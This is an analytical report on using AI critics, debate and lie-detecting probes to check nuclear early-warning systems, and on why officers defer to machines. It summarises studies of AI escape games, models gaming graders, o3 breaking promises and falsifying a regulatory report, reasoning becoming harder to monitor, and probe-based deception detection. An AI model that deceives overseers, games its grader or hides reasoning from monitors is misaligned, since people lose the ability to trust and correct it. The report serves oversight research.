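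They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9 percent chance.

Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. A model could be much weaker in general but nearly as good at a particular game, so a 400-point gap in general ratings does not always mean a 9 percent chance of winning. The researchers estimated the following success rates for oversight at that gap.

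| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger model, which then supervises an even stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

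In Wargames, one model played an AI at a fictional company called OpenMind and tried to win people's trust and escape, while another played the company's monitor. Each submitted five actions per simulated month for five months. A third model described what happened and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. The game was not a military exercise, so the 9.4 percent is weak evidence about an officer's chance of catching a mistaken warning.

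Debate's much higher success rate should be compared with the 50 percent that a judge would get by picking sides at random. At a 400-point gap, hearing the debate barely helped the judge. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters with higher general ratings were no harder to judge. Nobody has rated warning officers on this scale, so the percentages cannot be used to forecast results at a warning centre.

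### How people judge AI arguments

The judges in both studies were AI models, and people may respond differently. Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed.

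An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still not much better than guessing, but people who felt surer were right more often. Across the debate and group experiments, people were right 61.3 percent of the time after reading a debate, and 74 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining separate votes, with more weight on confident ones, raised group accuracy to 65.3 percent. Group discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further, which is another reason for officers to record separate verdicts before they talk.

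Officers would also know which answer the warning system preferred and that it was usually right. *Confirmation bias* tested how knowing this affects people, using 192 participants who questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The chatbot alone was right on 75 percent of the questions, and people using it were right on 71 percent. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. In a separate experiment, people who searched online to check an AI's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

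Presentation can sway judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early information, without changing the facts of the story. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit. Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical debates may show a smaller effect.

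Further evidence suggests that conversation helps people more than a bare verdict does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones in conversation, but not when people saw only a hint. In one of its experiments, however, this advantage was significant for human persuaders but not for AI ones.

In another method, two AIs work together to find the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step on which their answers depend. Either AI can change its mind, and the judge sees the whole exchange. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found that weak judges were 62.1 percent accurate on expert-level questions with this method, compared with 49.2 percent with debate. In a warning centre, the crux might be whether a heat signature is glare,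 which an officer could check. But the method assumes that both AIs reason reliably and follow instructions, and the experiments included only questions on which at least one AI began with the right answer.

### When true statements mislead

A judge who checks every fact can still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI analysts true statements arranged to suggest rumours they did not establish. In one case, an analyst read that a police officer was at the start of an attack and that he had died, and concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65 percent of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent when five analysts voted or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the same evidence.

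Hu and colleagues reduced these errors by checking whether any single statement directly supported the conclusion. The same check would be useful to officers, but it could also lead them to reject good warnings. In the earlier example, none of the 200 weak signals directly showed that an attack was coming, but together they raised its probability to 94.5 percent.

That example is also hard for a critic, because if the machine has slightly overrated every signal, the critic has no single bad signal to point out. Theorists of AI debate worry about a similar difficulty, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater builds an argument so complicated that its opponent cannot efficiently show where it goes wrong.

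Debaters can also use accurate claims to influence a judge on other matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can keep winning while choosing claims that convey something unrelated to the question. This can happen even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. A warning system whose arguments survive debate may therefore still not be candid.

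### Checks with known odds

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a stricter form of dialogue. A person questions an AI about its claim, but only small checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence. A fluent explanation matters only if it leads to such a check. The person accepts the claim after enough passes and rejects it at the first failure.

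More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose each check has a 50 percent chance of exposing a false claim, regardless of earlier results. A false claim then has about a 3 percent chance of passing five checks (0.5⁵) and a 0.1 percent chance of passing ten. But if the person checking also wrongly rejects a true claim in one check out of 20, a true claim has only a 77 percent chance of passing five checks (0.95⁵) and a 60 percent chance of passing ten.

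The method needs claims that are definitely true or false, and a known limit on how often each check goes wrong. Engineers might be able to supply those limits for a claim about a sensor fault, but not for one about a foreign leader's intentions, because nobody knows how often a reassuring sign accompanies a secret decision to attack.

### A system that argues against the alarm

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an algorithm similar to a critic for nuclear warning. It would produce arguments that no launch was happening, even when everyone feared that one was. Sankaran drew the idea from Perroots and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles in 1983. Both men relied on instinct, whereas the algorithm would give decision-makers evidence for restraint. Sankaran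 suggested training it on past false alerts.

Training only on those alerts would not be enough, because "false alarm" is the right answer to all of them. A system could get every one right by always giving that answer, and officers would then learn nothing from its objections to an attack warning.

A critic that is free to agree would be more informative than one that always objects. Suppose the critic correctly identifies 90 percent of false alarms and 90 percent of real attacks, and its errors are unrelated to the warning system's. Its objection would lower the warning's 94 percent probability of a real attack to about 64 percent, as the officer's separate "no" did earlier. Its agreement would raise the probability to 99.3 percent, which is above the earlier 95.2 percent threshold for acting and could therefore shift the decision towards launching. People who want the second system only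 to discourage launching would have a reason to prefer one that always argues for restraint, although officers could then learn only from its arguments, because it would object in every case.

How useful those arguments are depends on whether officers can test them in the time available. The table lists five arguments the system might make about the heat signature described at the beginning of this report.

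| Argument against an attack | What an officer could do | Possible within minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise data has entered the live system. | Call the people running exercises and inspect the data feed. | Yes, if they answer |
| The heat is solar glare. | Compare the sun's position with the satellite's line of sight, or look at data from a satellite with another view. | Usually |
| Radar should have detected a missile by now. | Ask the radar crew to search that patch of sky. | Only if a missile there would already be above the radar's horizon |
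| Nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. | Count the reported missiles. | The count, but not the assumption about how wars start |
| The ship movements belong to an exercise. | Look for something that an attack would require and an exercise would not. | Probably not |

Petrov used the argument about numbers, recalling that he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. This was a sensible reason for doubt, but an enemy might begin with a small strike, and a phone call could not settle whether one would.

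Even a confirmed fault would not rule out an attack. If an officer confirms that a satellite is seeing glare, the warning system could recalculate the probability of an attack without that satellite. If the probability falls from 94 percent to 10 percent, the warning depended mostly on bad data. If it falls only to 90 percent, the other evidence still points to an attack. The officer would check one small fact, and the machine would weigh the evidence. This works only if the system can recalculate quickly and the bad data has not already affected how its software interpreted the other sensors' data.

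### What the experiments had that a warning centre lacks

Elasky and colleagues could show that a critic was better than its judge because they had hundreds of answers that software could mark. For nuclear attacks, developers would have to rely entirely on simulated data, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). A critic with an excellent peacetime record could also fail in a crisis, a danger Paul Scharre raised for warning systems in Breaking Defense (2025).

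The judges in those experiments could also see the whole problem, but an officer could not read weeks of intelligence during an alert. A critic with the same data as the warning system might repeat its mistakes, as the analysts in the study by Hu and colleagues repeated one another's.

Time is less of an obstacle if the debate or critique is short. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study had six speeches of up to 100 words each, which would take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A single 100-word critique would take 25 seconds. Questioning the critic would take longer. Participants in *Confirmation bias* spent about seven minutes on each question, while by some estimates the president has only two or three minutes to decide.

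No enemy interfered with the programming problems or the detective stories. In a real crisis, an adversary could try to deceive the sensors, and the same false data could reach the warning system, the critic and the officer. An adversary planning a surprise attack would want the critic to persuade the officer that the warning was false. A critic could therefore protect against accidental false alarms but make deliberate deception easier.

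Officers might also ignore an AI critic. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate had little effect on how appropriately groups used AI advice. People tended to treat it like a person, which may have made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss the question.

### Why it could still help

The case for an AI critic is strongest when its job is narrow. It would look for technical reasons why a warning might be false, using information the warning system lacks, such as maintenance records, exercise schedules and the position of the sun. It would not need to know what a foreign leader intended. In November 1979, a program with access to the exercise schedule might have suggested within seconds that officers check for a training tape.

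This design would restore some of the missing conditions. Engineers can usually find out afterwards whether a sensor was faulty, and they can create harmless faults in a test system, so they could score the critic on many cases with known answers. Commanders could then see whether it spots faults better than officers do. Because the critic would have separate information, it would be less likely to repeat the warning system's mistakes. Officers might not need a long debate, since a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit in the experiments.

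Even an imperfect critic could be valuable if leaders would otherwise act on the machine's warnings. In the earlier example of twelve disputed alerts, eleven real and one false, acting on all of them lost 20M and acting on none lost 11M, where M is the loss from failing to act on a real attack.

Suppose leaders act unless officers confirm a fault that the critic has pointed out, and that this prevents a response to half of false alarms but to only one in 100 real attacks. The expected loss is then about 10.1M, with 10M from false alarms and 0.11M from real attacks. That is roughly half the loss from acting every time, but only slightly less than the loss from always refusing. If the critic instead led officers to dismiss one real attack in ten, the total would rise to 11.1M, slightly more than the loss from always refusing.

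## Whether the system reports what it has inferred

A critic can only examine what the warning system reports, which may differ from what the system has inferred. Suppose the system's internal calculations can tell real missiles from an enemy's decoys. On this alert they correctly indicate decoys, but the screen still shows the officers a 94 percent chance of attack.

An officer who relies on the system's report needs the system's conclusion to be accurate and the report to state that conclusion. "Inferred" here means only that the system's internal calculations contain the information and use it. The system need not be conscious or intend to deceive anyone.

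A good record doesn't settle either point in a new case, because people score the reports without seeing the conclusions behind them. Suppose a system reports a 94 percent chance of a real attack on each of 1,000 alerts. It has inferred 94 percent for 990 of them, but only 5 percent for the ten with clever decoys. If the inferred probabilities are well calibrated, about 931 of the alerts will be real attacks, compared with the 940 expected from the reports. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the record would look fine even though the reports were badly wrong on the ten alerts where an enemy was trying hardest to mislead.

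### The vault and its cameras

AI researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains it with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve.

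Some of those actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room, and the footage would look fine either way. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have computed what would happen to the diamond or the camera, so it already contains the information people need.

The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

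This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into terms people use. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and reports that.

The translator reports what the system has inferred, while the simulator reports what people would conclude from the footage. Whenever people judge a case correctly, both give the same answer and get the same training score. They differ only when the footage would fool people, and developers have to leave those cases out of the training because they have no reliable answers for them. If some training answers are wrong because people made mistakes, the simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores better than the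 translator.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two worlds with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers with any hidden detail of the scene, without reporting the theft.

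In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved mathematically that a training method that depends only on how a system behaves cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They count an answer as honest if it matches what the system has inferred, whether or not that is true. The proof doesn't show how often training would produce a simulator, and it doesn't rule out a guarantee from methods that look inside the system.

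### Spoofed sensors

In a warning centre, the officers watching satellite and radar data are like the people watching the vault's camera. The adversary is like the thief, and might spoof the sensors by feeding them signals that imitate or hide an attack. The table shows what each kind of reporter would tell the officers, assuming the system has inferred the truth in every case.

| What is happening | Direct translator reports | Human simulator reports |
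|---|---|---|
| Missile test announced in advance | No attack | No attack |
| Attack with clear tracks | Attack | Attack |
| Crude decoy that officers would recognise | No attack | No attack |
| Spoofed signals that would convince officers | No attack | Attack |
| Attack disguised as a space launch | Attack | No attack |

The simulator fails in the last two cases, where officers most need help. In the others it would build up an excellent record.

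A warning system that only advises does not control what its sensors detect, unlike the vault AI, which chooses the actions that fool the camera. This removes one of Christiano and colleagues' reasons for not relying on extra sensors, that people shouldn't have to keep adding them as protection against their own AI. Their other reason still applies. A sophisticated enough plan might fool all the sensors at once, so dual phenomenology makes spoofing harder but can't rule it out.

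Warning has another advantage over the vault, because the truth about an attack often comes out. If no missile lands, developers can label the alert a false alarm even though every officer on duty believed it. Training on those labels would penalise a reporter that simulated the officers. A reporter that predicted what investigators would conclude a week later could still pass, but it would mislead people only when the investigators were also fooled. Investigators are unlikely to be fooled about missiles in flight but much more likely to be fooled about a foreign leader's intentions, which may still be in dispute decades later.

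Exercises could supply spoofed attacks that developers know are fake, but only of the kinds the exercise designers had thought of. Botched deceptions could supply more examples. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes a diamond watched by two cameras and suggests that a poor attempt to fool them would probably leave evidence. Similarly, if a spoof fooled a satellite but not a radar, developers could label the disagreement as tampering. They could then check whether the pattern inside the system in such cases also appears when the sensors agree. This depends on failed and successful deceptions producing similar patterns, and they may not.

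### Models that learn to please their grader

The vault is only a thought experiment, but experiments have given evidence that training can steer a model towards what its grader rewards, even when its developers intend something else. Like the training on human ratings described earlier, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the grader is often an automated program. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues high scores behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

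In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then took the same test. The researchers used documents instead of stating these preferences in the instructions because a capable model might recognise such instructions as a test.

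The method was tested on models trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but gave weak results for a model trained to please users.

They then tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

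| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded task completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed style preferences more closely, although the increase was small or uncertain in some.

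The falsified report is the closest of these examples to a misreported warning. It shows that a model can give a false account when it has learned that the grader will reward one. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, nearly all of which involved code. None of the tests measured whether a model would report one probability after inferring another. The results therefore make that failure more plausible for a warning system, but they don't show how common it would be.

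The way a system is graded can also distort its warnings. The Brier score rewards a system for reporting the probability it has inferred, but developers might penalise missed attacks 20 times as heavily as false alarms because they think waking the president for nothing does little harm. If p is the inferred probability, the report with the lowest expected penalty is then 20p/(20p + 1 − p). A system that had inferred a 44 percent chance of attack would therefore minimise its expected penalty by reporting 94 percent.

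Commanders could detect this distortion if they had enough cases, because only 44 percent of the warnings rated 94 percent likely would come true. They could then correct the figures or change the scoring. A human simulator would be much harder to detect, because it is right whenever people can check its answers.

### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a warning system wrote that the heat signatures looked like decoys and then reported an attack, anyone who read the reasoning would see the discrepancy. Reading the reasoning does sometimes reveal deception. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 wrote that it would deceive the supervisor by making a promise and breaking it.

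*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that overseeing a model by reading its written reasoning might not keep working. More reinforcement learning could make that reasoning less legible. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its answers. Even rewarding only good-looking answers could have some of this effect, because the same parts of a model often produce both the reasoning and the answer.

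Newer evidence suggests that written reasoning is already becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening. The technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

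One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve without writing anything down would take the student about six minutes.

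OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with text prediction.

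The progress that would make the imagined warning system superhuman would probably also leave more of its reasoning unwritten. The system might weigh 200 weak signals internally and write only a short justification for the result. A complete record could be just as unhelpful in a crisis, since an officer reading 240 words a minute would need 83 minutes to read 20,000 words. A second AI could read it in time, but officers would then have to rely on that AI's judgment.

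Written reasoning is still worth keeping and reading, because an explicit statement that a signal looks fake would be a strong reason to doubt a report of an attack. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the report is honest. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness that it never put into words.

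### Reading internal activity

Researchers found those signs by examining the numbers a model computes as it works. A common tool for this is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as the pattern that accompanies false statements. Probes need little computation, so one could score a warning without taking much of the officers' time.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a clear example of a model not reporting information it has. Asked whether arguments were valid, a small language model answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials. Half the arguments were invalid, so it was right 50 percent of the time. A probe of its internal activity was right 89.8 percent of the time on the same trials. A habit of answering "yes" is enough to produce this gap, without any concealment.

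Detecting deliberate falsehoods is harder, because someone has to establish what the model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicted a fact established earlier in the transcript. They then tested the probes on transcripts that did not show whether the model was lying. Two differently trained models both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, their transcripts looked alike, but the probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

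A warning centre needs this kind of test because the words "94 percent" look the same whether or not the system has inferred that figure. But if misreporting is rare, most of the probe's flags could be wrong even though it wrongly flags only 3 percent of accurate reports. Suppose the system misreports on one alert in 1,000 and the probe performs as well as it did in the experiment. Out of 100,000 alerts, the probe would correctly flag 94 of the 100 misreports and wrongly flag 2,997 accurate reports, so only about 3 percent of its flags would be right. If the system misreported on one alert in ten, about 78 percent would be right. To interpret a flag, officers would need to know roughly how often the system misreports, and they have no obvious way to find out.

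The probe might also have learned to track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the system believes it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns of this problem in probes for truth. It would be a serious weakness in nuclear warning, because a good spoof makes a false story seem coherent and likely. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports detector failures when models play characters who contradict what the model would normally say.

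Such mistakes are hard to find without reliable examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers had too few cases they could confidently label as honest or deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since made progress by using models with implanted goals and cases where the transcript establishes whether the model was deceptive, but they acknowledge that most of their training data is artificial. Their probes also target only statements the model believes to be false, so they could miss a misleading selection of true statements.

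Knowing whether an attack happened does not solve the labelling problem. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) studied models trained to admit when they had given a false answer. One experiment used difficult questions that a model consistently got wrong, usually by giving the same answer. When the admissions used in training matched the correct answers but contradicted what the model believed, the training mostly failed to make it more honest elsewhere. When the admissions matched the model's mistaken beliefs, much of the benefit returned.

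Developers of a warning system should not label every false alarm as a lie. If a decoy fooled the system, its report of an attack was honest but wrong. Even a perfect probe for lying would not flag that report, and officers would be making a serious mistake if they took the probe's result as confirmation of an attack.

A probe for one specific kind of misreporting may be more realistic than a general lie detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that matching probes to particular types of deception could improve detection by more than three times as much as using the best single probe. They recommend deciding which threats matter and building probes for those. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) takes this approach to models that cheat to get a higher score, and describes an internal signal that accompanies the cheating.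 Developers of a nuclear warning system could train a probe to detect whether the system has inferred that a sensor is showing something false. They could create many labelled examples by feeding false data to a test system, then try the probe on kinds of spoofing that were not in its training data.

### Whether a narrow detector avoids the problem

One reply is that all this concerns general-purpose language models, and a warning system need not be one. A narrow detector might take in only satellite and radar data and output the probability that an object is a missile. Its training data would include nothing about officers, graders or nuclear strategy, so it would have little basis for predicting what a person would believe. Developers could train it on missile tests and space launches, where they know what each object was, so the training would reward accuracy rather than persuasiveness.

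This is a good reason to worry less about misreporting, but the training labels still matter. If they came from officers' past judgments, the detector would learn to reproduce those judgments, including the mistakes. It would then behave like the human simulator without containing any model of a human. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that only answer questions and pursue no goals of their own, so a lack of goals does not guarantee honesty. But their proof assumes a system that adapts perfectly to every change in its environment, and a narrow detector would fall far short of that.

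Narrow systems can also be right for the wrong reasons. Højmark and colleagues cite a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. A missile detector could similarly learn to recognise familiar test sites and then fail when an attack came from elsewhere. It would then accurately report a wrong conclusion. Engineers could look for such errors by testing the detector on launches from unfamiliar places, which is easier than finding out whether a general-purpose model is reporting what it has inferred.

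A narrow detector cannot assess whether an adversary is preparing to attack, because that requires intelligence reports, intercepted messages and some understanding of people. A warning centre could use both a narrow detector and a general-purpose model, and show officers the detector's output separately, before the model had interpreted it. If the model then reported missiles in flight and the detector found none, officers would know which claim to check with the radar crew.

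## Why officers and organisations come to defer

A second reading from a separate detector helps only if officers are still willing to disagree with the main system. Research on pilots, doctors and soldiers suggests that many people who work with a machine that is usually right become less willing to disagree with it, and their organisations may give them further reasons to defer.

In a 1992 flight-simulator study, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, although other instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses this result to introduce automation bias, which means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants.

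### Deference, bias and aversion

Deference means adopting the machine's conclusion in place of one's own, which is often sensible when the machine is more accurate. Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake from automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice despite knowing that the machine is more accurate.

Hindsight is a poor way to judge whether an officer was right to defer. An officer who always follows a machine that is right 99 percent of the time will repeat all of its mistakes, but may have been right to follow it each time. Whether deferring was right depends on what the officer knew at the time. The table gives four cases, in each of which the machine estimates a 94 percent chance of attack.

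| What the officer knows | What the officer does | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has a good record on alerts like this, and there is no other evidence | Accepts the 94 percent | Warranted deference |
| Somebody has loaded an exercise tape into the live system | Accepts the 94 percent anyway | Automation bias |
| The machine has a good record but raised a false alarm last month | Ignores the 94 percent | Algorithm aversion |
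| The machine has a good record, and a mistaken launch would be catastrophic | Accepts the 94 percent but advises against launching | None of these, since the officer believes the machine |

Jovchevski and colleagues hold that a person shows automation bias only if evidence against the machine's output is within reach, meaning that someone with the right training could recognise it with reasonable effort. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at this evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway.

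By that definition, an officer who follows a false warning that nobody could have checked in time has not shown automation bias. The officer may still have trusted the machine too much, for instance by treating its success with missile tests as proof that it can infer a foreign leader's intentions. But experiments on automation bias usually need a task in which people could have caught the mistake, so their results are weaker evidence about uncheckable warnings than they might seem.

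It can also be hard to show that a particular person was biased. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 estimates, they replaced their own answer with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. One objection to calling this bias is that experts who doubted their own estimates had good reason to switch.

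Jovchevski and colleagues reply that doubting your own judgment does not make an AI system any better. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk, and the officer follows it despite knowing that its data included too few such people. The argument is convincing for the loan officer, who knew of a specific weakness in the system, but less convincing for the pathologists, because the counts do not show what each of them knew about the AI's weaknesses.

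### How a good record lowers people's guard

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of earlier experiments, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people had only one task. The task was typically a diagnosis, and the advice was hard to verify. They also reported that people made more automation bias errors when an aid's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied between high and low.

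That comparison is between steady and fluctuating accuracy, so it does not show that a machine that is always 99 percent accurate produces more bias than one that is always 90 percent accurate. Lyell and Coiera also caution that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. Still, a very accurate machine might make people careless, because they learn to check by finding mistakes and such a machine makes few. If it is wrong on one serious alert in 100, an officer who handles 20 such alerts in a career has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it fail (0.99²⁰).

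*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that experts who work with highly accurate systems verify less, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the system fails. Less checking does not necessarily make the overall result worse. Suppose one machine gets 100 of 1,000 alerts wrong and officers catch half of those errors, leaving 50. A better machine gets ten wrong, and officers who have stopped checking catch none. They are still much safer with the better machine. The danger is that commanders will still rely on officers to catch errors when they no longer do, and the ten errors may come in the worst crises.

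A newer experiment shows that even a short run of success can affect people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
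|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The study had no group that saw the system fail early, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the ten good suggestions.

People may also keep their own reading of the evidence but act on the machine's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave trainee doctors wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. An officer might likewise think a heat signature is probably glare and still pass on the AI's warning of an attack.

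Fluent explanations from a machine could also make officers more likely to defer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that people are less likely to work out an alternative when a language model gives them a coherent recommendation. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

Many of the experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had reason to finish quickly and knew little about the tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real work found much weaker bias or none. Expertise would therefore probably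 protect warning officers somewhat, but the mammogram results are an exception to this pattern, so it may not be enough.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Tao Burga ran an experiment much closer to nuclear warning for an honours thesis at Brown University. *Tao Burga*, the think tank IAPS's profile of its fellow, describes the thesis as a comparison of people and language models. The 113 human participants read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

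All participants saw 25 readable indicators, such as whether North Korean communications had suddenly gone quiet. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI using the same indicators. Burga controlled what these assessments showed. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw the AI get all four right, and the other saw it fail once, by giving a clearly unreasonable estimate for a low-risk crisis.

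In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |
| AI with a flawless record | 31.4% |

The AI's flawless record covered only four cases. Even if those cases were independent and typical, four correct answers would show with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate was below about 53 percent. The AI also had no information that the participants lacked. And even if the 67 percent figure were right, it would be far below the 95.2 percent threshold in the earlier example. By any of these standards, the people who launched because of the AI trusted it too much.

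The groups were so small, with the percentages representing 3 of 34 people, 4 of 44 and 11 of 35, that a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and only 9 percent had a military affiliation. The AI gave its estimate and its recommendation together, so the experiment cannot show which persuaded people. Participants could also read all the evidence, but officers with an uncheckable warning could not.

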